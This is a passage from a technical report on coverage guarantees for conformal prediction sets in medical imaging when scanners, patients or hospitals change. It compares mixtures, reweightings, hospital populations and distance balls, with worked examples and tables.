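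The third premise has a short proof. Suppose a method has at least 90% coverage under every deployment distribution. Choose any image x and any label y, and consider a deployment in which every patient has image x and diagnosis y. Coverage there is the probability that the prediction set C(x) contains y, which must be at least 90%. Since x and y can be anything, the method must include each label, right or wrong, with probability at least 90% for every image. With four possible diagnoses, the set would contain at least 3.6 of them on average.

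A deployment in which every case has the same image and diagnosis is not clinically plausible. But a hospital that rules it out has started to define a class of shifts, and must decide what else to rule out. The hospital could instead promise nothing about coverage and rely on monitoring, which is reasonable for some uses, but then the 90% coverage figure applies only to the calibration data.

### Recalibrating at each hospital

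Recalibration restored coverage in the Camelyon17 experiment, and a hospital with enough diagnosed cases should recalibrate the model on them. A common objection is that this makes a guarantee for other distributions unnecessary, but Mehrtens and colleagues themselves warn that repeating recalibration for every setting may be a very large burden.

Recalibration also comes too late for the first patients on a new scanner, because the hospital needs their diagnoses to recalibrate. The Scottish service had trouble finding enough cancers after its software upgrade. The new guarantee applies to patients like those used for recalibration, so another upgrade can invalidate it. To know how much change it can accept before recalibrating again, the hospital needs a guarantee for a class of shifts.

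A hospital that borrows cases from others needs to collect fewer of its own. *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2024) does this for predictions of how long children stay in hospital after heart surgery. The method estimates one threshold from the target hospital's cases and one from each of the other hospitals, adjusting the latter for differences in recorded patient characteristics. It then averages the thresholds, giving little or no weight to hospitals whose threshold is far from the target hospital's.

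Liu and colleagues need this safeguard because they think similar patients are unlikely to have the same distribution of outcomes at every hospital, given differences in populations and treatment. Their method still requires some known outcomes from the target hospital. Its coverage is approximate, improves as the samples grow, and applies only to that hospital.

### Learning the new distribution from unlabelled images

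A hospital gets unlabelled images sooner than diagnoses, so it might use the images to estimate the shift and then apply the matching correction. This can work well for changes in prevalence. Podkopaev and Ramdas estimated the new class frequencies from unlabelled cases in a dataset of wines graded by quality, and coverage was only slightly worse than with the true frequencies. Their proof for estimated frequencies holds only as the samples become very large, and it assumes that the appearance of each class has not changed.

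For covariate shift, no method can give an exact guarantee of this kind for a finite sample. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) considers a method that uses labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. The method is meant to ensure, with 95% confidence in the calibration sample, that at most 10% of sets miss the true outcome. If it does so for every covariate shift, then almost every possible outcome, right or wrong, must have at least an 85% probability of being included in the set. The paper proves this for continuous outcomes and reports a similar result for discrete labels. The problem arises because the new patients may be concentrated among images so rare in the old data that the calibration sample contains none of them.

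*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves a similar result for ordinary coverage. An informative finite-sample guarantee requires complete knowledge of either the density ratio or the probability of each outcome given the input. The paper also offers a method with a weaker guarantee. Its coverage approaches the target in large samples if it estimates at least one of these two quantities well enough. A hospital could use this method, but it wouldn't know how large a sample it needed to get close to the target.

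Both kinds of estimate start by assuming which part of the distribution has stayed the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas call it "hopeless" to reason about uncertainty in a new setting without information about the type of shift. As the pneumonia example showed, a new scanner and a rise in prevalence can produce identical model outputs, so a hospital can't use the outputs to confirm the assumption. A hospital that assumes only prevalence has changed is therefore relying on a class of shifts, whether or not this is stated in its guarantee.

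### Adapting as diagnoses arrive

Online methods adjust the threshold after each confirmed diagnosis, without assuming anything about the shift. The best-known of these methods, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed error rate α with a working rate αₜ and updates it after patient t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the set missed the diagnosis and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls how fast the working rate changes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001.

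Adding up the updates over T patients gives the total number of misses:

αT + (α₁ − αₜ₌T₊₁)/γ.

Once the working rate reaches zero, the method includes every label and can't miss, so the rate never falls below −0.009. If it starts at 0.1, the second term is therefore at most 0.109/0.01, or about 11. After 1,000 patients, the method can have missed no more than 110 times, however the scanner has changed. On scanner C from the earlier example, the working rate would have to fall to about 0.011, which would take about nine extra misses.

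This is a strong result, but it concerns average coverage over past patients, not the probability that the next set contains the correct label. A method could ignore the images and achieve the same long-run coverage by giving every label to nine patients in ten and no label to the tenth. The COVID-19 study found that adaptive conformal inference restored coverage under severe shift but made the sets substantially less informative.

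The calculation also assumes that each diagnosis arrives before the next patient. If biopsy results take two weeks and the hospital scans 500 patients on scanner C in that time, about 195 sets will miss the diagnosis before the first update, compared with 50 at the promised rate. Many patients never have a biopsy, particularly if the model and the radiologist both classify them as healthy. The method would then adjust its threshold using only the patients who had one, whose scores may differ from everyone else's.

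## Ways to define a class of shifts, and what each guarantees

A hospital that can't wait for diagnoses from a new scanner has to set its threshold in advance, for a stated class of shifts. Write 𝒬 for the class and Q for any deployment distribution in it. The target is

Q(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every Q in 𝒬,

where the probability still averages over possible calibration samples. Suppose the hospital compares every label's score with a single threshold. As Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, explain, the lowest threshold that works is then the highest one that any member of the class needs. In the earlier three-scanner example, where the mean scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, scanner B needs a threshold of 1.78 and scanner C needs 2.28, so a class with all three needs 2.28. A class can therefore be large without being expensive, as long as none of its members is much harder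 than the data the hospital calibrated on.

Researchers have built such classes from known sites, from reweightings of the calibration data, from a population of hospitals and from distances between distributions.

### Known sites and all their mixtures

Suppose a hospital has diagnosed images from K sources, such as scanners or sites, with distributions P₁ to P_K. A mixture takes a share πₖ of its patients from source k, and the shares add up to 1. If the prediction sets have at least 90% coverage on every source, then on any mixture

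Q(Y ∈ C(X)) = Σ πₖ Pₖ(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ Σ πₖ · 0.9 = 0.9.

With a threshold of 1.78, for example, coverage is 96% on scanner A and 90% on scanner B. If 30% of patients go to A and 70% to B, overall coverage is about 92%. The hospital doesn't need to know these shares, and they can change every week.

If the hospital knows which scanner produced a new image, it can simply use that scanner's own threshold. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, deal with the case where the source of the new image is unknown:

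1. For each source, compare the candidate label's score with that source's calibration scores. The p-value is the share of scores at least as high, counting the new image as one of the cases.
2. Take the largest of the p-values.
3. Include the label if this p-value is at least α.

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration cases from each of two scanners, A and B, and 4 scores from A and 14 from B exceed the score for granuloma. The p-values are 5/100 for A and 15/100 for B. The larger one is above 10%, so granuloma goes into the set.

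The result is the union of the sets each source would give on its own. If the patient was scanned on B, then B's set already has 90% coverage, and adding labels from A's set can't remove the true diagnosis. The method requires the source of every calibration case but not of the new patient, so it still works when the scanner field is empty at deployment. Each source needs at least about ten calibration cases, because with fewer, its own set would include every label, and so would the union.

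A union can also be larger than necessary. Suppose two hospitals have different diagnosis probabilities for patients with the same image:

| | Lung cancer | Granuloma | Metastasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The smallest set that reaches 90% is {cancer, granuloma} at hospital 1 and {cancer, metastasis} at hospital 2, so the union has all three labels. But {cancer, metastasis} alone reaches 92% at hospital 1 and 94% at hospital 2. Yang and Jin avoid this waste by giving all sources a shared score, based on

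h(x, y) = Σ λₖ(x) · fₖ(y∣x),

where fₖ(y∣x) is the probability of label y for image x at source k. The weight λₖ(x) is positive only for sources whose coverage would otherwise fall short at that image. With equal weights in the example, metastasis gets 0.16 and granuloma 0.14, so both hospitals prefer metastasis as the second label. In experiments on satellite images and medical service data, Yang and Jin report that learning a shared score made the sets much smaller than a union based on separate scores. Errors in the learned score can make the sets larger, but they don't affect the coverage guarantee.

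### What mixtures leave out

A new scanner model is not a mixture of old ones, even if its images look intermediate between theirs. A prediction model might handle sharp images and smooth images well but fail on an intermediate reconstruction it was not trained on. Mixtures also keep each source's patient population fixed. If scanner A starts to serve older patients, its images no longer follow P₁, and the proof doesn't apply.

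The hospital can include that change by treating each combination of scanner and age band as a separate source. Three scanners and four age bands would give 12 sources, and mixtures of them would include any change in the age mix on any scanner, as long as nothing else changed within each age band. But every source needs enough calibration cases, and a source with unusually difficult patients can make everyone's prediction sets larger.

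The sources can also be diagnoses. Mixing them in different proportions then gives every possible change in prevalence, which is why the separate thresholds for each diagnosis described earlier protect against any prevalence shift.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) covers shifts beyond mixtures of the sources by assuming that the probability of each diagnosis given the image is the same at every source and in deployment. For a new image, the method picks the source with the largest share of its own training cases nearby, and calibrates mainly on that source's cases in the same neighbourhood. The threshold for young patients could come mainly from one hospital's cases and the threshold for old patients from another's, even if no combination of the two hospitals matches the new clinic's age mix. The guarantee is approximate and also assumes that every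 kind of image at the new clinic occurs at some source. A new scanner can break both assumptions, as the earlier nodule example showed.

### Reweighting by a chosen family of functions

A hospital can also describe a shift by how much more common it makes each kind of case. The density ratio w(x, y) measures this for a case with image x and diagnosis y, so a shift towards older patients gives their cases a higher w. The hospital can choose a family of possible ratios and require coverage under all of them, instead of estimating one ratio.

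Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed a method for families of functions of the image and other recorded inputs, such as age. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, extend it to functions of both the image and the diagnosis. For every w in the family, the aim is

E[w(X, Y) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0,

where the average is over the calibration distribution, and 1{…} is 1 if the set contains the true diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. If w is the density ratio for Q, its average is 1. The equation then says that coverage under Q is exactly 1 − α.

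The method replaces the single threshold with a function, t(x, y) = β₁Φ₁(x, y) + … + β_dΦ_d(x, y). The hospital chooses the functions Φ, and the software chooses the numbers β to minimise the average pinball loss over the calibration cases. For a case with score s and threshold t, the loss is

- (1 − α)(s − t) if the score is above the threshold, and
- α(t − s) if it is below.

With α = 0.1, a score above the threshold adds nine times as much to the loss as a score the same distance below it. The constant threshold that minimizes the loss is therefore the 90% quantile of the scores.

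Raising the threshold slightly, by an amount proportional to w(x, y), adds 0.1 · w to the loss for each case below its threshold and subtracts 0.9 · w for each case above. At the minimum these changes must balance, so the weighted share of cases below their threshold is 90%. This is true for every w that the functions Φ can form, so coverage holds under the whole family.

Suppose the hospital chooses a constant, an indicator for patients over 65 and an indicator for scanner B, and the fitted threshold is

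0.70 + 0.08 · [over 65] + 0.05 · [scanner B].

An older patient on scanner B then gets a threshold of 0.83. If the share of older patients rises from 50% to 80%, the density ratio is 0.4 for younger patients and 1.6 for older ones, or 0.4 + 1.2 · [over 65]. This ratio is in the family, so coverage stays at about 90% without the hospital having to estimate the new share.

Changes that arrive together can fall outside the family even when each change on its own is inside it. Suppose scanner B's share also rises from 50% to 80%, independently of age. The two ratios multiply:

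| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or under | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 |
| Over 65 | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 |

In the hospital's family, moving from scanner A to scanner B must add the same amount to the ratio in both rows, but here it adds 0.48 in one row and 1.92 in the other. The hospital can fix this by adding an indicator for older patients on scanner B, which gives each of the four groups its own threshold.

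The sets can be smaller than those for unknown mixtures, because easy groups keep their low thresholds. With the earlier example's figures, the average set on scanner A contains 0.33 wrong labels if each scanner has its own threshold, and 0.71 if scanner B's threshold is used for both. But the hospital needs to know which scanner was used for every calibration case and every new patient.

### Functions of the diagnosis, and uncertain group membership

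If the functions can depend on the diagnosis, the class includes prevalence shifts, since an indicator for each diagnosis gives that diagnosis its own threshold. The hospital can also add narrower groups, such as cancers in patients over 65, to protect against a change in that group alone.

The functions can take values between 0 and 1. If the scanner field is missing, a classifier might give a case a 0.7 probability of coming from scanner B, and the hospital can use this probability, computed for each case, as one of the functions. If the probabilities are correct given both the image and the diagnosis, averaging over all cases weighted by them is the same as averaging over the real scanner-B cases, so coverage on scanner B is about 90%. This is better than the 79% lower limit in the earlier scanner classifier example, but it requires a stronger assumption. The hospital can't check the probabilities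 without some images whose scanner is recorded.

The guarantee also has an error term. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration sample, Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the quantity that should be zero is at most

max|w| · (c√(d/n) + d/n + 0.9 · √(2 ln(4/δ)/n))

when α = 0.1, where n is the number of calibration cases, d is the number of functions and c is an unspecified constant. Take the shift to 80% older patients, with a largest weight of 1.6, 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 5%. The last term alone allows an error of 13 percentage points, so the proof can't promise more than 77% coverage. With 100,000 cases the same term shrinks to 1.3 points. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst-case bound, but a hospital with 1,000 cases shouldn't describe the result as a proven 90%.

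Bairaktari and colleagues also give a version whose error shrinks faster, as 1/n instead of 1/√n. This version bounds the error only on average over calibration samples, and it must solve a new regression for every test image, as the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès does.

### A new hospital from the same population

None of the classes so far includes a hospital with its own scanners, staff and patients, unless it resembles some combination of the calibration data. The hierarchical method of Lee and colleagues covers such a hospital by treating hospitals themselves as a sample from a larger population. With K calibration hospitals, the threshold is the smallest t for which

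(1/(K + 1)) · Σ (share of hospital k's scores that are at most t) ≥ 1 − α.

The left side can't exceed K/(K + 1), so a 90% target needs at least nine hospitals and a 95% target at least 19.

The number nine also follows from a simpler method in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018), which picks one case at random from each group. Those cases are exchangeable with a case from a new group, so ordinary conformal prediction works, and it needs at least nine cases, one from each group. A thousand extra images from one hospital give a clearer picture of that hospital's distribution but no information about how much the next hospital may differ.

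Nine hospitals are enough for a finite threshold, but not for a stable one. As Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, point out, the method uses the quantile at level (1 − α)(K + 1)/K of the real scores, giving each hospital equal weight. At a 90% target this has the following effect:

| Calibration hospitals | Quantile of their scores |
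|---|---|
| 9 | 100% |
| 20 | 94.5% |
| 50 | 91.8% |
| 100 | 90.9% |

With nine hospitals, the threshold is the highest score of any case. If each hospital supplied 500 cases, a single badly exposed X-ray among the 4,500 could make every patient's prediction set too large to use. Lee and colleagues prove that, without ties, coverage for K hospitals exceeds the target by at most 2/(K + 1). This bound rules out 100% coverage only when there are more than 19 hospitals.

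The guarantee also differs from the target at the start of this section because it averages over hospitals. If 80% of hospitals have 95% coverage, the other 20% can have 70% and the average is still 90%. A company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals could reasonably promise this average, but it is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know its own coverage.

The calibration hospitals must also resemble a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model. A set of nine university hospitals doesn't meet this condition if the model will be used in a rural clinic. The guarantee also doesn't cover a software upgrade that reaches every hospital after calibration, because the calibration data were collected before it.

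A new hospital often has a few diagnosed cases of its own. Mallick and colleagues use half of these to adapt the score to the hospital and the rest for calibration. Because the other hospitals have different numbers of cases, the method removes one of them at random from the calibration data and treats the new hospital as if it had the same total number of cases as the one removed. This keeps the finite-sample guarantee but assumes that a hospital's size is unrelated to how its scores are distributed. That is doubtful in medicine, where large hospitals tend to receive the hardest cases. Mallick and colleagues' test on real data used incomes from a household survey, not hospital data.

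### A ball around the calibration scores

The remaining methods can be used without knowing which site or patient group any case belongs to. They use a measure of distance between distributions and guarantee coverage for every deployment whose distribution falls within a chosen radius, a set called a ball.

Cauchois and colleagues use f-divergences, a family of distances computed from the density ratio between the new distribution P and the old one P₀. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(dP/dP₀) under P. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, it is half the squared difference in their means. Scanner B's mean score is 0.5 above scanner A's, so the divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125.

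Coverage depends only on how much probability lies below the threshold. This reduces the search over every distribution in the ball to a problem with two outcomes, below and above. Let β be the share of A's scores below the threshold. The least divergence that can lower this share to 90% is

0.9 ln(0.9/β) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − β)).

Suppose a hospital sets its threshold at the β quantile of scanner A's scores, with β above 0.9. Coverage can't fall below 90% anywhere in a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball around A's score distribution if the KL divergence of Bernoulli(0.9) from Bernoulli(β) is at least the ball's radius. With a radius of 0.125, the smallest such β is about 0.988, so the hospital must use the 98.8% quantile of A's scores, a threshold of 2.24. Scanner B needs a threshold of only 1.78 for 90% coverage, which is the 96.3% quantile of A's scores.

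The difference comes from protecting against every other shift in the ball. In the worst case, the hardest 1.2% of A's patients become eight times as common and make up 10% of the new patients, while all other patients become slightly less common. A new referral route for difficult cases could produce a shift like this. The difference remains even if the hospital only ever buys scanner B.

The higher quantile also needs more data. With the 99 calibration cases from this report's first example, the threshold would be the highest score instead of the 90th lowest. With fewer than about 80 cases, no score would be high enough to serve as the threshold.

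If the real shift is larger than the radius, coverage falls gradually. Scanner C's divergence from A is 0.5, four times the radius. The formula still guarantees about 76% coverage at a threshold of 2.24, given enough calibration cases, and actual coverage on C is 89%.

### Why images can be far apart and scores close

The radius of 0.125 applies to scores, and the divergence between images can be much larger. Suppose the noise in a 512 by 512 X-ray is independent across pixels, and a new detector raises every pixel by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. Nobody would see the change, but the pixels' divergences add up to 262,144 × 0.01²/2, or about 13. Under the formula, protecting against every shift of that size would require more than 10⁵⁷ calibration cases.

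Yet the same change might barely affect the scores. A score condenses each image and its diagnosis into one number, so images that a classifier could easily tell apart can have nearly the same score. If every image from the new scanner has a distinctive noise pattern, the image distributions don't overlap and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is infinite. If the pattern doesn't affect the model's output, the divergence between the score distributions is zero.

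Two score distributions are never further apart in f-divergence than the image distributions they were computed from, by the data processing inequality. Cauchois and colleagues can therefore define the class by the scores, so that it contains every deployment whose score distribution is in the f-divergence ball, however different its images look. This avoids the density ratios that made weighting impractical for scanners with recognisable images.

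But the class is harder to describe to a clinician. A hospital can't tell from a manufacturer's specifications whether a scanner will move this model's scores by less than 0.125. The same scanner can be inside the ball for one model and outside it for another. Computing the scores also requires the true diagnosis, so a hospital can't tell from unlabelled images whether a new scanner is inside the ball.

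### Treating image shift and diagnosis shift separately

Using one ball for every change is needlessly conservative about changes that a hospital can observe. Unlabelled images can show the hospital that its patients are older, but not whether the same image now implies a different diagnosis. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) therefore corrects for the change in images by density-ratio weighting and uses a ball only for the change in diagnosis given the image. The threshold is a weighted quantile at the higher level that the ball requires. The method reduces to that of Cauchois and colleagues when the weights are equal, and to ordinary density-ratio weighting when the ball's radius is zero.

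For full images, the density ratio is as hard to estimate as before. But the same argument works with age in place of the image, if the ball limits how far the scores can change within each age group. Take the earlier clinic where the share of patients over 65 rises from 50% to 80%, and allow a further divergence of 0.02 within each age group:

1. The change in age has a divergence of 0.8 ln(1.6) + 0.2 ln(0.4) = 0.193.
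2. A single ball for age and scores together needs a radius of 0.193 + 0.02 = 0.213. At that radius, the hospital must use the 99.5% quantile.
3. With the age change corrected by weights, the ball's radius is only 0.02. The hospital uses the 94.9% quantile of the weighted scores.

Separate treatment is much easier here because age is on record and simple to count. If the hospital estimates the ratio badly, coverage can fall below the target. Ai and Ren prove a bound on this loss that grows with the error in the weights, and offer a variant that can compensate for poor weights if the scores are modelled well.

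### Small changes to many scores and large changes to a few

A slightly softer reconstruction might raise every patient's score by a little, while a processing fault ruins a few images completely. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, build a class from these two changes. Every score may move by up to ε, and then a share ρ of the cases may take any score at all. The threshold is

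(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε,

apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration sample. The change from scanner A to scanner B raises all scores by 0.5. With ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0, the threshold is 1.28 + 0.5 = 1.78, exactly what B needs. If the hospital also allows 2% of cases to go completely wrong, it uses the 92% quantile, and the threshold rises to 1.91.

The share ρ must be smaller than α. If 10% of cases can have any score, a finite threshold can miss all of them, and coverage falls below 90% if it misses any other case. The formula then requires a quantile of 100% or more. This rules out the total-variation distance, the special case ε = 0. Total variation is the smallest share of cases that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Between scanners A and B it is about 0.20, although no score moves by more than 0.5. A ball of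 that radius also includes a population where 20% of patients have scores of a million, so the prediction sets have to contain every label.

The following table compares the cost of several classes that just contain scanner B, or go slightly beyond it. The last column uses the earlier assumption that each scan has three wrong labels, whose scores on A average 2.5:

| Class | Quantile of A's scores | Threshold | Wrong labels in an average set on A |
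|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A only | 90% | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| Mixtures of A and B | 96.3% | 1.78 | 0.71 |
| All scores move by up to 0.5 | 96.3% | 1.78 | 0.71 |
| The same, plus any change to 2% of cases | 97.2% | 1.91 | 0.83 |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 0.284 | 97.8% | 2.02 | 0.94 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, radius 0.125 | 98.8% | 2.24 | 1.20 |
| Total-variation ball, radius 0.20 | None | None | 3 |

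The chi-squared divergence, the average under P₀ of (dP/dP₀ − 1)², is another f-divergence that Cauchois and colleagues consider. All the balls contain scanner B's distribution, so some are more conservative than others only because of the other distributions they contain. Their ranking depends on the shift. The change from A to B is a uniform rise in scores, which suits the Lévy–Prokhorov ball well, but a shift that makes hard patients three times as common would suit an f-divergence ball better. The mixture class is only as conservative as the least conservative ball, but a hospital can use it only if it already has diagnosed images from B.

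Aolaritei and colleagues also relate their class of shifts to changes in the image. If the score changes by at most k for each unit of change in the image, an image change of size ε moves the score by at most kε. In tests with added noise and altered labels, they found that a proven value of k was too large to be useful, so they used k = 2. Coverage stayed above 90%, while ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage as the changes grew. However, k = 2 is not a proven bound, so the results support the method but do not guarantee coverage across the image-level class.

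They also tested on photographs from wildlife cameras that had been moved to new places, where each photograph had 182 possible labels. The best combinations of ε and ρ gave 90% coverage with about seven labels per set. But they found these combinations by measuring coverage on the labelled test images, and a hospital won't have labelled images from a scanner it hasn't installed.

### Which plausible shifts each class contains

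The CT scanner in a lorry, described earlier, shows how much the classes differ. It combines a new machine with healthier patients and smaller cancers. Mixtures of existing hospital scanners don't contain this shift. Reweighting by age and diagnosis accounts for the patients but not for the machine or the smaller cancers. The population of hospitals contains it only if that population includes mobile units and they were as likely as other sites to supply calibration data. A distance ball contains it if the combined effect on the scores is small enough, whatever the causes.

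| Class | What the hospital needs | Plausible shifts it contains | Plausible shifts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of known sources | The source of each calibration case | Patients moving between existing scanners or sites | A new scanner or software version; a new patient mix within a source |
| Chosen reweightings | The chosen attributes for calibration cases and new patients | A new age mix; a new prevalence, if the functions include the diagnosis | A new kind of image; joint changes that the functions can't express |
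| A new hospital from the same population | The hospital of each calibration case, and at least nine hospitals | Another hospital of the same kind, on average | An upgrade that reaches every hospital later; a type of hospital that was never sampled |
| f-divergence ball | A radius, but no metadata | More hard cases; a new scanner with a moderate effect on scores | A large change in scores; scores that could not occur before |
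| Weighting plus a ball | A radius, and the attributes or images used for weighting | A measurable change in patients, plus a moderate change in the rest | Kinds of patient absent from calibration; a large change in the rest |
| Lévy–Prokhorov ball | ε and ρ, but no metadata | Slightly worse images for everyone and failures in a few | Large changes affecting more than a share ρ of patients |

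## Choosing a class of shifts and checking it at a hospital

The proofs in the previous section take the size of the class as given, whether it is a radius, a pair of values for ε and ρ, or a list of sites. A developer or hospital has to choose that size before the new scanner arrives. The main evidence for this choice is how far the model's scores have moved in the past.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

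A developer with diagnosed images from six hospitals can treat each of them in turn as the new one:

1. Leave out one hospital, and retrain the model without it if its images were in the training data.
2. Compute the 90% threshold from the other five hospitals.
3. Compute the threshold that the left-out hospital needs for 90% coverage of its own patients.
4. Record the difference.

Suppose five hospitals give a threshold of 1.32 and the sixth needs 1.70, on the score scale of the earlier three-scanner example. With a threshold of 1.32, coverage at the sixth hospital would have been about 82%. If this difference of 0.38 is the largest of the six, a class that allows every score to rise by up to 0.4 would have protected all six hospitals.

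The developer could also record the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions, here about 15 percentage points. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proves that average coverage can't miss its target by more than this gap, apart from small terms for sample size and tied scores. In the example, coverage falls by only 8 points. The gap is also a poor measure for setting the size of a class of shifts, because protection against every 15-point change would require the 105% quantile, which doesn't exist.

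Holding out random patients instead of whole hospitals would show almost no shift. Cauchois and colleagues point out that a random split makes the two parts of the data exchangeable by construction, so it overestimates later coverage.

A hospital can apply the same steps to its own past upgrades, comparing the thresholds it needed before and after each one. This requires the date of each upgrade and enough diagnosed patients from before and after it. A hospital that has had only a few minor upgrades could not use them to anticipate one like the Scottish mammography upgrade, which roughly tripled the recall rate.

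### Looking for the hardest patients in one archive

A hospital with data from a single site can look for variation within that data. Cauchois and colleagues reason that future data could shift as much as parts of the present data already differ from the rest. For images, their procedure might run as follows:

1. Describe each calibration image by an embedding.
2. Choose a direction among the embeddings, which puts the images in order. The hospital can draw many directions at random, or use half the cases to find the direction in which scores rise fastest and keep the other half for the next steps.
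3. Set a minimum group size, such as a fifth of all patients. Along the chosen direction, find the group of at least that size with the lowest coverage.
4. Raise the threshold until that group has 90% coverage. With random directions, raise it until this is true for most of them, say 95%.
5. Convert the threshold into the radius of an f-divergence ball.

Suppose the hardest fifth of patients reaches 90% coverage when the threshold is the 97% quantile of all scores. The corresponding Kullback–Leibler radius is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.97) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.03) = 0.053. Given enough calibration cases, the guarantee then holds for every shift within that radius, not only shifts towards that group.

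The minimum group size is still a judgement. Lowering it from a fifth to a tenth would give a larger class of shifts, and the data don't show which is right. Cauchois and colleagues call their method heuristic and describe the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question.

They tested it on everyday photographs from newly collected versions of well-known test sets. Ordinary prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage however the direction was chosen, and they weren't much larger. These results are encouraging, but a new scanner may produce images unlike any in the archive, and then no group of past patients can be used to estimate how the model will perform on them.

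### Allowing for missing records

Blank metadata fields can hide part of a shift, so the class of shifts has to be wider. Suppose the archive lists scanner B for 180 calibration cases, and the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis in 162 of them, or 90%. Another 20 cases have no scanner on record, and the sets miss the diagnosis in six of them. In the worst case, all six misses came from B and the other 14 cases did not, so coverage on B is 162/186, or 87%. A cautious hospital would raise the threshold until this worst-case coverage reaches 90%.

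If a classifier has filled in the scanner field, its mistakes tend to make the scanners look more alike than they are. In the earlier two-scanner example, 82% of the images labelled B and 3% of those labelled A came from B. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the diagnostic model's, a true difference of 10 points in coverage would look like a difference of about 8. The hospital should therefore increase any difference it measures by about a quarter.

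### The next hospital may be unlike the last six

If the next hospital were exchangeable with the six in the developer's data, it would have a 1 in 7 chance of needing a higher threshold than all of them. With 19 hospitals the chance would be 1 in 20.

But assuming exchangeability here makes the reasoning circular. A hospital wants a class of shifts because its future patients and scanners may differ from past ones, yet it uses past ones to set the size of the class. Past sites indicate how large future shifts could be only if future sites resemble them, and more data from the same kind of hospital doesn't test that. If the largest rise on record is 0.4, a hospital can add a margin by allowing 0.5, but the margin is a judgement about equipment and patients, not a statistical result. Phantom scans and the manufacturer's list of changes can inform that judgement, and data from patients scanned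 after the change can test it.

### How much 100 local patients can show

Once the hospital has confirmed diagnoses for some of its patients, it can count how many of their prediction sets contained the confirmed diagnosis. If true coverage is 90%, the observed coverage in 100 randomly chosen patients has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, so a result anywhere from 84% to 96% would not be unusual.

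Suppose the hospital stops using the sets if they fail for 15 or more of 100 patients. It would stop unnecessarily about 7% of the time if coverage were 90%, and would notice a drop to 85% only about 54% of the time. With 400 patients and a threshold of 50 failures, it would stop unnecessarily about 6% of the time and notice the drop about 93% of the time.

The hospital needs a sample of this size for each group it wants to check separately. In a screening service where 1% of women have cancer, a sample with 100 cancers has to include about 10,000 women.

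### The luck of the calibration sample

The calibration sample adds a second source of variation, even if nothing has shifted. For scores without ties, You and colleagues give the variance of true coverage over calibration samples as

r(n + 1 − r) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)),

where n is the number of calibration cases and r is the rank of the score used as the threshold. With 99 cases and the 90th score, the standard deviation is again 3 points.

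The two spreads are equal here only because both samples have about 100 patients. Testing more patients makes the measurement more precise, but it doesn't improve the threshold. A hospital with an unlucky calibration sample might have 86% coverage until it recalibrates. If it calibrates on 99 patients and tests on 100 others, both spreads affect the result, and the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 4.2 points.

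Kladny and colleagues' December 2025 critique shows how little the usual guarantee ensures when the calibration sample is small. They repeatedly calibrated a classifier for nine types of tissue in colon slides, using only ten images each time. Average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed, but 19% of the calibration samples gave coverage below 85%. Theory predicts about 20%, because with ten cases the threshold is the highest score, and the chance that all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the distribution is 0.85¹⁰. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

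As a remedy, they recommend a less well-known guarantee that applies to the calibration sample the hospital actually has, at a stated level of confidence. For the ordinary threshold from 99 cases, it gives 94% confidence that coverage is at least 85%. To be 95% confident of at least 90%, the hospital must use a higher score:

| Calibration cases | Ordinary threshold | Threshold for 95% confidence | Average coverage at the higher threshold |
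|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27th score | 29th score | 96.7% |
| 99 | 90th | 95th | 95.0% |
| 200 | 181st | 188th | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 916th | 91.5% |

With fewer than 29 calibration cases, no score is high enough for this guarantee. Kladny and colleagues consider the guarantee practically useful only for very large calibration sets. That seems right for a few dozen cases but too pessimistic for 200, where the prediction sets become only somewhat larger. The calculation assumes independent patients and no shift, so it has to be combined with a class of shifts.

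### Right on average and wrong at each hospital

A check that pools patients from several hospitals can miss a failure at every one of them. You and colleagues studied this problem in September 2026 using intensive-care records, not images. They predicted in-hospital deaths from data recorded on each patient's first day in intensive care. Their main dataset has 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, and a smaller one covers six care units at one hospital.

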